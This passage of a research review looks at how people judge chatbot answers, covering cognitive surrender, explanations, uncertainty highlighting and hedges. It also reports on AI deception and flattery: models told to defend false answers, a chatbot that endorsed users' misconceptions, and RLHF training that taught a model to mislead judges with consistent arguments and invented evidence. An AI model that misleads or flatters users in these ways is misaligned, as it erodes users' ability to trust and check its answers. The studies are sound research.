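Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence, from 65% to 77%, and confidence was not reliably lower among people who had received more faulty answers. Averaged over puzzles with correct and faulty chatbot answers, accuracy rose much less, from 46% to about 51%, so people became more overconfident. In Study 3, where people rated their confidence after each puzzle, they were about as confident when the chatbot was faulty as when it was correct. Their ratings were still somewhat informative, since a rating 10 points higher went with 22% greater odds of being right.

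Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", but they write that it is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system that is usually better than oneself may be the best policy. Their data support this. Even with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, people with access did slightly better overall than people without it. Participants also had no reason to expect so many errors from a chatbot, let alone planted ones. However, they were bad at telling which answers to reject.

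### Time limits, payment and feedback

Shaw and Nave report that people accepted faulty answers 79.8% of the time in Study 1 and 73.2% of the time across all the studies. Both rates cover only the puzzles on which people opened the chat and received a faulty answer. The pooled rate is lower mainly because it includes a group in Study 3 that was paid for correct answers and got feedback after each answer.

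| | Correct AI answers accepted | Faulty AI answers accepted | Puzzles solved without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 93% | 80% | 46% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80% | 75% | 47% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67% | 72% | 33% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 88% | 80% | 42% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92% | 58% | 64% |

The time limit in Study 2 made people worse at the puzzles, mainly because those who rejected a faulty answer found the right one less often. It hardly changed how often people accepted a faulty answer. Working out the true answer is a separate skill from noticing a false one, and it takes longer. In the pooled data, the share of faulty answers that people replaced with the right answer fell by about 12 points under time pressure, to 6%, while the share they replaced with a different wrong answer rose by about 8 points, to 14%.

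Payment and feedback had a larger effect. Participants in that group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the faulty answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the control group, so they were better at telling faulty answers from correct ones, not just more suspicious.

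However, the paid group had also become much better at the puzzles. They solved 64% without AI and 45% with a faulty chatbot, while the control group solved 42% and 31%. A faulty chatbot therefore lowered the paid group's score by about 19 points and the control group's by about 12. Each person attempted only one puzzle without AI, so this isn't good evidence that the faulty chatbot lowered the paid group's score more, but there is no sign that it lowered it less.

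Because the same people received both payment and feedback, Study 3 can't show which of the two helped. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested payment alone, on questions that hardly anyone knows enough about to check an answer. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animated film *Momo*. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the model they used got them wrong almost every time. The five experiments had 3,132 participants in total, who could always decline to answer.

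Someone who knows nothing about a film can't spot a false claim about it, but can still say "I don't know." Participants with AI rarely did. In the third of the four numbered studies, they declined to answer 2% of the questions, compared with 32% for participants without AI. Across the unpaid groups, correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers, not just "I don't know" responses. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one study that measured it.

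When each correct answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one cost 10 cents, participants with AI declined 8% of the questions and got 16% right, compared with 11% when there was no payment. They still lost an average of 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about half a cent, so they would have saved money by ignoring the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement rather than their capacity to do so. The payment results only partly support this. In the two studies that reminded people of the stakes before every question, payment closed about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI. Larger sums might have closed more. Seeing a specific wrong answer may also make a faint memory of the right one harder to recover, which would be a loss of capacity.

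### The ability to find an error or the prompt to look

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) studied car shopping, a more ordinary thing to ask a chatbot about than puzzles or film trivia. Participants imagined that they ran a delivery service and decided which of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, 90 people made five such comparisons. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a search tool that answered in sentences, based on the early OpenAI model GPT-3.5.

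The first four comparisons were easy for the model. People chose correctly 95% of the time with the model and 92% with ordinary search, a difference that could be due to chance, and the model roughly halved the time they took. The fifth involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, when the task called for the space with them folded down. That made the roomier car look like the smaller one. With ordinary search, 93% of people still chose correctly, but only 47% did with the model.

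Of the 51 people using the model, 27 ended up with an incorrect response, and all of them chose the wrong car. The other 24 (47%) received accurate responses, often because they had worded the question differently or asked for each measurement separately, and all of them chose the right car. Nobody questioned a wrong response. Afterwards, people who had used the model and people who had used ordinary search rated their results equally reliable.

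These participants could probably have found the error, but little in the response gave them a reason to look for it. A cargo figure for the wrong seat position is still a plausible number, and only someone who knew the car would find it odd. Checking it would have taken one more query, and they had up to ten for each comparison.

The second experiment comes close to a direct test. All 120 participants used a model-based tool, this time to make three comparisons. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last comparison. The response to that query often contained an error, which a second query would usually reveal. One group saw plain text. A second group saw numbers in red if the model had generated them with a probability of 50% or less, and in green otherwise. A third group saw the same red highlighting, but the other numbers were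 left uncolored.

On the last comparison, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone. Accuracy on the two easier comparisons was high in all three groups. The difference came largely from people who saw a red number and asked again. With plain text, 19 people began both of the last two comparisons by asking the model directly which car had the better ratio. All 19 got the first right and the second wrong, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question at any point. In the two groups with highlighting, 5 of the 24 people who opened with such a question followed it up when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the last comparison, when it was wrong.

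People missed this kind of error, then, mostly because nothing prompted them to check. They had a way to find the mistake, and many used it once something drew their attention to a particular number. Still, about half saw a warning colour and did not ask again, and accuracy stayed far below the 93% achieved with ordinary search in the first experiment (a loose comparison, since that experiment used a different model). The researchers also made checking unusually rewarding, since the tool had the correct figures ready for a second query, whereas a real chatbot may repeat its mistake.

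Nearly half of the people in Study 1 could solve the puzzles unaided, so many who accepted a faulty answer needed only a reason to think. With the same prompting, the rest would have rejected the faulty answer but been unable to find the right one. For the film questions, more thought would rarely have helped, and the best response was often to admit ignorance or look elsewhere. A general warning to "think critically" would therefore most help people who are already able to find the answer.

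### Whether true claims persuade better

In the studies described so far, the false answers came with a short rationale at most. An adviser who has to defend a false claim in conversation may contradict itself or use bad arguments, which would give listeners more to notice. If listeners do notice, the advisers whom Jones and colleagues told which answer to defend should have been more persuasive when that answer was true.

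Differences in how sure participants were explain why the results look inconsistent. The table shows how often advisers persuaded participants who disagreed with them.

| | Participants' average confidence beforehand | Adviser defending a true answer | Adviser defending a false answer | Type of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments 1 and 2, first conversation, language model | about 92% | 84% | 57% | Exploratory |
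| Experiment 1, final conversation, language model | 21% | 76% | 82% | Preregistered |
| Experiment 4, final conversation, language model | 90% | 78% | 63% | Preregistered |
| Experiment 4, final conversation, human adviser | 90% | 65% | 33% | Preregistered |

When participants were unsure, the truth gave the model no advantage. An exploratory analysis of the final conversation in Experiment 2, also on questions where people were unsure, found the same result. The difference in the first row is large, but Jones and colleagues looked for it only after the planned test had found nothing, and it did not clearly recur in the comparable conversations of Experiment 3 (65% against 59%).

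Experiment 4 provides the best evidence because Jones and colleagues planned the test in advance and used questions on which people felt confident. The truth advantage was clear for human advisers, but for GPT-5 it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The direct test of that difference was not significant, so it remains unclear whether people notice false answers from other people better than those from a model.

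If the difference is real, it may have more to do with human speakers than with listeners. Human advisers often had to defend an answer they had earlier rejected. In those cases they won 74% of the time with a true answer and 26% with a false one. When they defended their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%. People seem to argue badly for answers they believe are false, much as Michaelian's few bad liars give themselves away.

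Language models sometimes failed in a similar way, by giving up the answer they had been told to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more after that. A model told to defend day 5 conceded in 54% of conversations. Across the experiments, models conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer, and in one of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. So part of the truth advantage came from the adviser abandoning the false answer, rather than from the listener noticing that it was false. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, but the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then.

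Everyday hallucinations may be harder to catch than these instructed falsehoods. The models in the experiment had to argue against the answer they would normally have given. A model that hallucinates is giving its normal answer, so it may not produce the strained arguments that exposed some of the false claims. No condition tested this.

### What prior knowledge protects against

In another exploratory analysis, Jones and colleagues pooled the 677 conversations, from all four experiments, in which a language model disagreed with the participant and the model's record could not have revealed the answer. The estimated truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

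Almost all of that change came from people who had started with the right answer. Of these, the model talked 82% of those who were 50% confident out of their answer, and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people who had started with the wrong answer, confidence made little difference (83% and 77%). Confidence seems to help when it rests on actual knowledge of the disputed point, which people can use against a false argument. If it only made people stubborn, it should have protected wrong answers as well as right ones.

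This is encouraging about human judgement, but it applies to few cases. On these deliberately hard questions, participants gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. About one in nine initial answers were both confident and correct. Even in those cases, by the estimate above, the model usually persuaded participants to change their answers.

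Knowing a field in general did not help. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but the model persuaded them just as easily. Only 3% of these self-ratings were at the "advanced" level, so the result may not apply to professionals. Enjoying effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, did help a little. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, people who scored higher on that trait or on a short intelligence test also accepted fewer faulty answers, while those who trusted AI more accepted more of them.

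Wrong beliefs make it harder to notice a false answer than having no beliefs at all, especially with a chatbot that tends to agree with its user. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices worked on a complex problem with a chatbot that either endorsed or corrected their misconceptions. They relied on the agreeable chatbot to their detriment in 47% of interactions, compared with 3% for the other. Yet 71% of participants did not notice the flattery, and participants rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Judging the answers by their plausibility could not have helped, because the false answers fitted what the novices already believed.

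## Explanations and answer length

An explanation gives a reader more to check than a bare date does. Suppose a chatbot says the Suez Canal opened in 1859, then adds that digging began that year and took a decade. Even a reader who knows nothing about the canal can see that the dates conflict. Sperber and colleagues noted that reasons also give a doubtful listener something to judge when people talk to each other.

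Language models usually give reasons without being asked. A model's explanation supports its answer but may not match how the model reached it. Yet when Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine took its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had found the answer. In most of the experiments below, the researchers chose the answer first and then had a model write in support of it, so wrong answers got explanations as readily as right ones.

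### What readers can tell from the text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people can tell from an answer's text alone about whether it is right. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, answered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got 50% to 63% of them right. Few participants knew the subjects well, so they had to rely mostly on what the model wrote.

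The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probability the model assigned to its chosen letter, relative to the other letters. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

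This comparison gives two measures. The calibration gap is how much further people's estimates are from the model's actual accuracy than the model's own confidence is, measured by expected calibration error. The discrimination gap is how much worse people's estimates are than the model's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC.

| | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates | Discrimination gap |
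|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so people did only a little better than chance, while the models' own confidence did much better. There was also a calibration gap for all three models. On the multiple-choice questions, it arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it reached the reader.

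### Longer explanations

In a second set of experiments, 179 of the participants saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had 24 to 34. The third kind gave no reasons, only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. At every length, the text described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure.

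People thought answers with short explanations were more likely to be right than answers with none, and they trusted answers with long explanations even more. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. Steyvers and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.23 for this comparison, meaning the data are about four times as likely if length makes no difference to discrimination as if it does.

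Both figures are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 in the table, probably because the researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right. A wrong answer was as likely as a right one to come with "I am sure". That would make discrimination harder at every length, so comparing the lengths is still fair. Any slight ability people had to tell right answers from wrong ones seems to have come from the question and the answer themselves, since a hundred words of reasoning did not improve it.

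Between people, the length of an answer may be a reasonable cue to knowledge, since someone who can talk about a canal for several minutes probably knows something about it. But a language model can produce a hundred fluent words about any canal, including one that doesn't exist. GPT-5's longer messages may partly explain why it out-argued the human advisers in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, though its arguments were also better.

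### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

People did respond sensibly to the stated confidence, giving lower estimates when the explanation expressed uncertainty and higher ones when it expressed confidence. Steyvers and colleagues therefore tried a simple rule with two cut-offs. The explanation is worded as "not sure" when the model's confidence is below the lower cut-off, "sure" when it is above the upper one, and "somewhat sure" in between.

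The researchers tested this rule by simulation. Different participants had seen the same question with different wordings, so they kept only the estimates where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Both gaps were smaller in this subset for all three models.

The rule made the wording depend on the model's confidence, which distinguishes right answers from wrong ones fairly well. People were already following the wording, and the rule did not make them any better at judging arguments.

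But participants' own answers did not improve. After judging the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, they chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases.

Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't by itself help people choose a better one in this task. Suppose a question has four options and the model's answer has a 40% chance of being right. The other three share the remaining 60%, so picking one of them at random gives a 20% chance. The option the model rates most likely of the four must have a probability of at least 25%, so if its confidence is roughly accurate, switching at random never improves the odds. People who don't know the subject should therefore keep even a doubtful answer if they have to choose on the spot. Knowing that it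 is doubtful would help if they could look it up or leave the question blank, but the task required a choice.

The models in this work are old, and current ones would get many more of these questions right, so the low accuracy is weak evidence of how today's chatbots perform. There is no obvious reason for readers' preference for longer explanations to have changed. The size of the discrimination gap is less certain to carry over, because it also depends on how much the text of right answers differs from that of wrong ones.

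### Explanations for right and wrong answers

After the think-aloud sessions, Kim and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly. For each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", an invented AI system whose explanations came from ChatGPT. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

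| Participants who agreed with the answer | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

In the first column, people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. People tend to get these questions wrong, so Theta's wrong answers were usually the ones that sounded right.

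An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points, which multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.8. It raised agreement with wrong answers by about 5 points. Agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. On a seven-point scale of how well each response justified its answer, participants gave explanations of right answers an average of 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers an average of 5.51.

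Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. After a wrong answer, 65% of participants who saw no explanation or sources wanted to ask one, compared with 28% of those who saw an explanation. The figures for right answers were almost the same, so explanations of wrong answers satisfied people about as well as explanations of right ones.

Whether this does harm depends on how often the model is right. With Theta right half the time, participants finished with 48% correct when they saw explanations without sources and 45% when they saw only answers. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had agreed at the same rates, they would have finished with 72% correct with explanations and 63% without. Explanations help users who would otherwise reject too many right answers, but in this experiment they did little to show people which answers to reject. Sources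 alone did better, lowering agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raising agreement with right ones by 6. However, these sources were real and relevant.

An older experiment with news headlines also found that explanations make wrong verdicts more convincing. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then revise their ratings after seeing a verdict from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

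Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations persuade people more than honest ones do. This conclusion is less secure because they measured persuasion by how far people's beliefs moved, and anyone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't move much further when an honest explanation agrees. The paper's results for headlines are safer than its results for trivia, because at least one of the printed trivia items wrongly treats a plane's black box as black, when it is orange.

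### Reasoning that readers can check

Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. GPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Twenty students saw only its answers, and another twenty also saw its explanations. The rest saw either explanations by human experts or the model's probability for each option.

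| | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | All questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The students with GPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time, but they left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

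The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which students had to work out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. Explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, did not improve accuracy any more than the answer alone did. In a smaller study, 27 students first solved such puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation in words or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer, and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

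The difference likely arises because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check a step in the explanation against the passage. With the shape puzzles, the reader first has to turn the words back into pictures. An explanation about Brazil's population mostly adds facts that the reader would have to look up to check.

This is plausible, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the model and the quality of the explanations along with the task, so their experiments can't isolate the cause. The groups were also small. The paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and overall accuracy, and one of the two is probably a mistake. Still, the overall gain of 24 points is large enough to take seriously.

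### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation could help readers who can't check an argument themselves by including the case against the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared this format with four others. For each format, 25 high-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems were right. The problems came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, and the model had got half of them wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

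One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the long working text the model produces before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth group saw an explanation written afterwards by a model told to explain why the answer was correct. The last group saw reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong. The last column of the table is calculated from the two acceptance rates.

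| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.2 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.4 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.6 |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.5 |

People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. Only those who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation.

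In Palod and colleagues' study, the summary and the full trace also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although the researchers conclude that only the two-sided format does and that the others persuade people whether the answer is right or wrong. The summary raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which gave it the highest d′ of any format. The bare answer was the worst format for "false trust", their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

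Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, and the paper reports no significance tests. The drop in the acceptance rate for wrong answers, from 54% to 47%, could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment gives the two-sided format modest support. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowdworkers checked factual claims. With ordinary explanations, they were faster than with a search engine and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Contrastive explanations, which set out both sides, reduced this problem but did not clearly outperform the search engine.

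There is reason to expect the format to work, because the case against a wrong answer can cite a real error. The case against a correct answer may be vaguer. In one example that Palod and colleagues print, the model had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed slips that somebody might make, such as forgetting to halve a quantity, but none that were in the solution. Readers who can tell a specific objection from a vague one could use that difference to judge an answer, though a single example can't show how often the arguments differ in this way.

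Participants also said that 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the reasoning traces helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though only the traces came from the model's work on the problem. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted it 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Perhaps people accept an answer when they can follow the reasoning, or they call the reasoning helpful when they already agree with the answer.

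### Contradictions

Readers can tell that something is wrong in the invented Suez example at the start of this section because the explanation contradicts the answer. This kind of flaw is unusually easy to use because readers don't need to know anything about canals to see that at least one of two contradictory sentences is false.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of its 12 explanations for right answers did. In one, Theta stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. They agreed with 73% of the wrong answers that had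 no explanation, so a contradiction seems to have cancelled most or all of the persuasive effect of explaining.

Even so, seven in ten participants accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Kim and colleagues relied on contradictions that happened to occur in three questions. People may have been less drawn to the wrong answers to those questions even without the contradictions.

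The headline experiment gives some further evidence that people check a language model's arguments to some extent, but not reliably. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true while the verdict was false. In one invalid explanation, the evidence that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" was that it had announced a bus tour. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when deceptive explanations were invalid than when they were valid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

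Contradictions also prompt people to look further. In the think-aloud sessions, one participant asked whether Tesla had launched its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed, spent three more rounds checking the separate facts and got the right answer.

A contradiction is strong evidence of an error, but a consistent explanation is only weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a quarter of its explanations for wrong answers contradict themselves, as Theta's did. An answer with a consistent explanation then has a 57% chance of being right, up from 50%. If only one in twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted itself, that chance would be 52%. As models become more coherent, readers will find fewer contradictions, and a consistent explanation will be even weaker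 evidence that an answer is right.

Training can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to give replies people are likely to approve of. They asked 35 people to judge answers that a small model gave, before and after this training, to questions about long passages. The judges had three minutes per question, and each passage was about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

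The training hardly improved the model's accuracy. But on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the training, and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and the model's invented evidence was more convincing.

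These models were far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The mechanism could still apply wherever models are trained to win approval from people who can't check the answers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people much less often.

Newer models also give fewer false answers, but those that remain may have fewer visible flaws. Users could still catch some of them by asking again in a new chat and comparing the replies. A model that is guessing at a date may give a different one the second time, even if each reply is coherent, but a model that has learned the wrong date will probably repeat it.

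## Hedges, confidence scores and highlighted doubt

Hedges are useful between people because a speaker who sounds sure and turns out to be wrong loses credibility. A friend who insists that the Suez Canal "definitely" opened in 1859 looks foolish when you find out it was 1869, while one who says "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1859" has warned you that the date may be wrong. Listeners can therefore treat confidence as some evidence of knowledge. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people rely on confidence most when they have no direct information about accuracy, as is the case for most people who ask a chatbot a question.

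A language model faces no consequences for sounding sure, but Steyvers and colleagues found that its internal probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than readers can. Developers could show those probabilities to users as a phrase, a percentage or a colour.

### From the model's probability to the user's decision

Showing a model's uncertainty helps users calibrate their trust only if several steps succeed, and each can fail. The model's probability has to be informative, the words or number on the screen have to reflect it, and the user has to read them correctly and respond sensibly.

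The probability itself may be misleading. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out from 24 similar ones. The model gave its chosen moves an average probability of 97%, but only 53% of them were right. When the researchers asked the model separately how likely each piece was, the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15, though the AUC was still only 0.65. When the data included more lookalike pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the model's stated doubt barely changed.

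A model may also have a useful probability but not include it in its answer. The three OpenAI models in that work, including GPT-5.5, asked for clarification on between 3.5% and 16.7% of turns, and proceeded without asking on most of the turns where they were least certain. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedges are poorly calibrated by default, and that explicit instructions or extra training can improve the calibration.

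People can interpret the same confidence score differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight young Americans who used AI at least weekly. Some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" will check less than someone who reads it as a 15% chance of error.

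Finally, a user may read the signal correctly but have no good way to act on it, like the people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues who had to replace a doubtful answer on the spot.

### Confident phrases in different languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou studied both the phrases that models use to express confidence or doubt and how people respond to them in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025). They gave GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. Models rarely use such phrases unprompted, so the prompts included ten sample answers with phrases such as "It's definitely" or "I think it might be". Human raters, or classifiers trained on their ratings, then labelled the models' phrases weak, moderate or strong.

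Rathi and colleagues define overconfidence as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong. For GPT-4o this was 11% in English and up to 18% in Mandarin. These figures are easier to interpret next to the models' overall error rates on the same questions:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all answers wrong | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, strongly worded answers wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
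| Llama 3.1 70B, all answers wrong | 33% | 42% | 66% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strongly worded answers wrong | 36% | 43% | 66% | 53% |
| People relied on a strong phrase | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |

All three models overstated their certainty when they used strong phrases, which the raters had defined as those expressing near-certainty. GPT-4o's answers were only slightly more likely to be right when they included a strong phrase, and Llama was wrong about as often when it said "definitely" as it was overall. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o left out the requested phrase in most of its English answers, and the researchers excluded those. It still suggests that a model's overconfidence varies between languages largely because its accuracy does.

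The last row comes from a separate experiment with bilingual people, 45 for each language paired with English. They saw very hard geography questions, such as what the capital of Malawi is, each with an AI's reply that broke off before the answer. Based only on the opening phrase, they chose between using the AI's answer and looking it up later.

The same people relied more on Japanese phrases of every strength, including hedges, than on English phrases of similar strength. Japanese speakers often use "I think" and "maybe" as a matter of ordinary style, so Japanese readers have good reason to give these phrases less weight as warnings. GPT-4o's output fits this custom, with 59% of its phrases weak in Japanese, while 80% were strong in Mandarin. Translating an English hedge word for word into Japanese could therefore lose much of the warning.

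Rathi and colleagues multiply the two rates to estimate the risk that someone relies on a wrong answer. For GPT-4o, the result is 12% in Japanese and 7% in English. These estimates cover only strongly worded answers, which are less common in Japanese, so they do not show that Japanese speakers accept more wrong answers overall.

People also tend to rely on a plain statement even more than on one with a phrase expressing strong confidence. "The canal opened in 1859" sounds certain without "definitely", and chatbots usually answer in that plain style.

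### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large experiments on how people react to a language model's hedges. Kim led it a little before the experiment with the invented system Theta. The researchers asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer. Most participants saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine but adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Half of the answers were wrong. All participants could also search the web.

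One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI.

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
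| AI with impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | |

First-person hedges lowered agreement and raised accuracy by nine points. Impersonal hedges moved both in the same direction, but the changes could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in accuracy, which weakens the case for first-person wording, though they did differ in how much they wanted to use the system. People without AI were as accurate as any other group, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time and 93% of the people without it searched the web.

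The accuracy gain is puzzling at first because the researchers placed the hedges at random. A hedge was as likely to appear with a right answer as with a wrong one, so it gave no information about which answers to reject.

The likely explanation is that hedges prompted people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also did better on unhedged answers than people who never saw a hedge. When the AI was wrong, the first-person group got 52% of the questions right if the answer was hedged and 44% if it wasn't, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. Seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people warier of the whole system.

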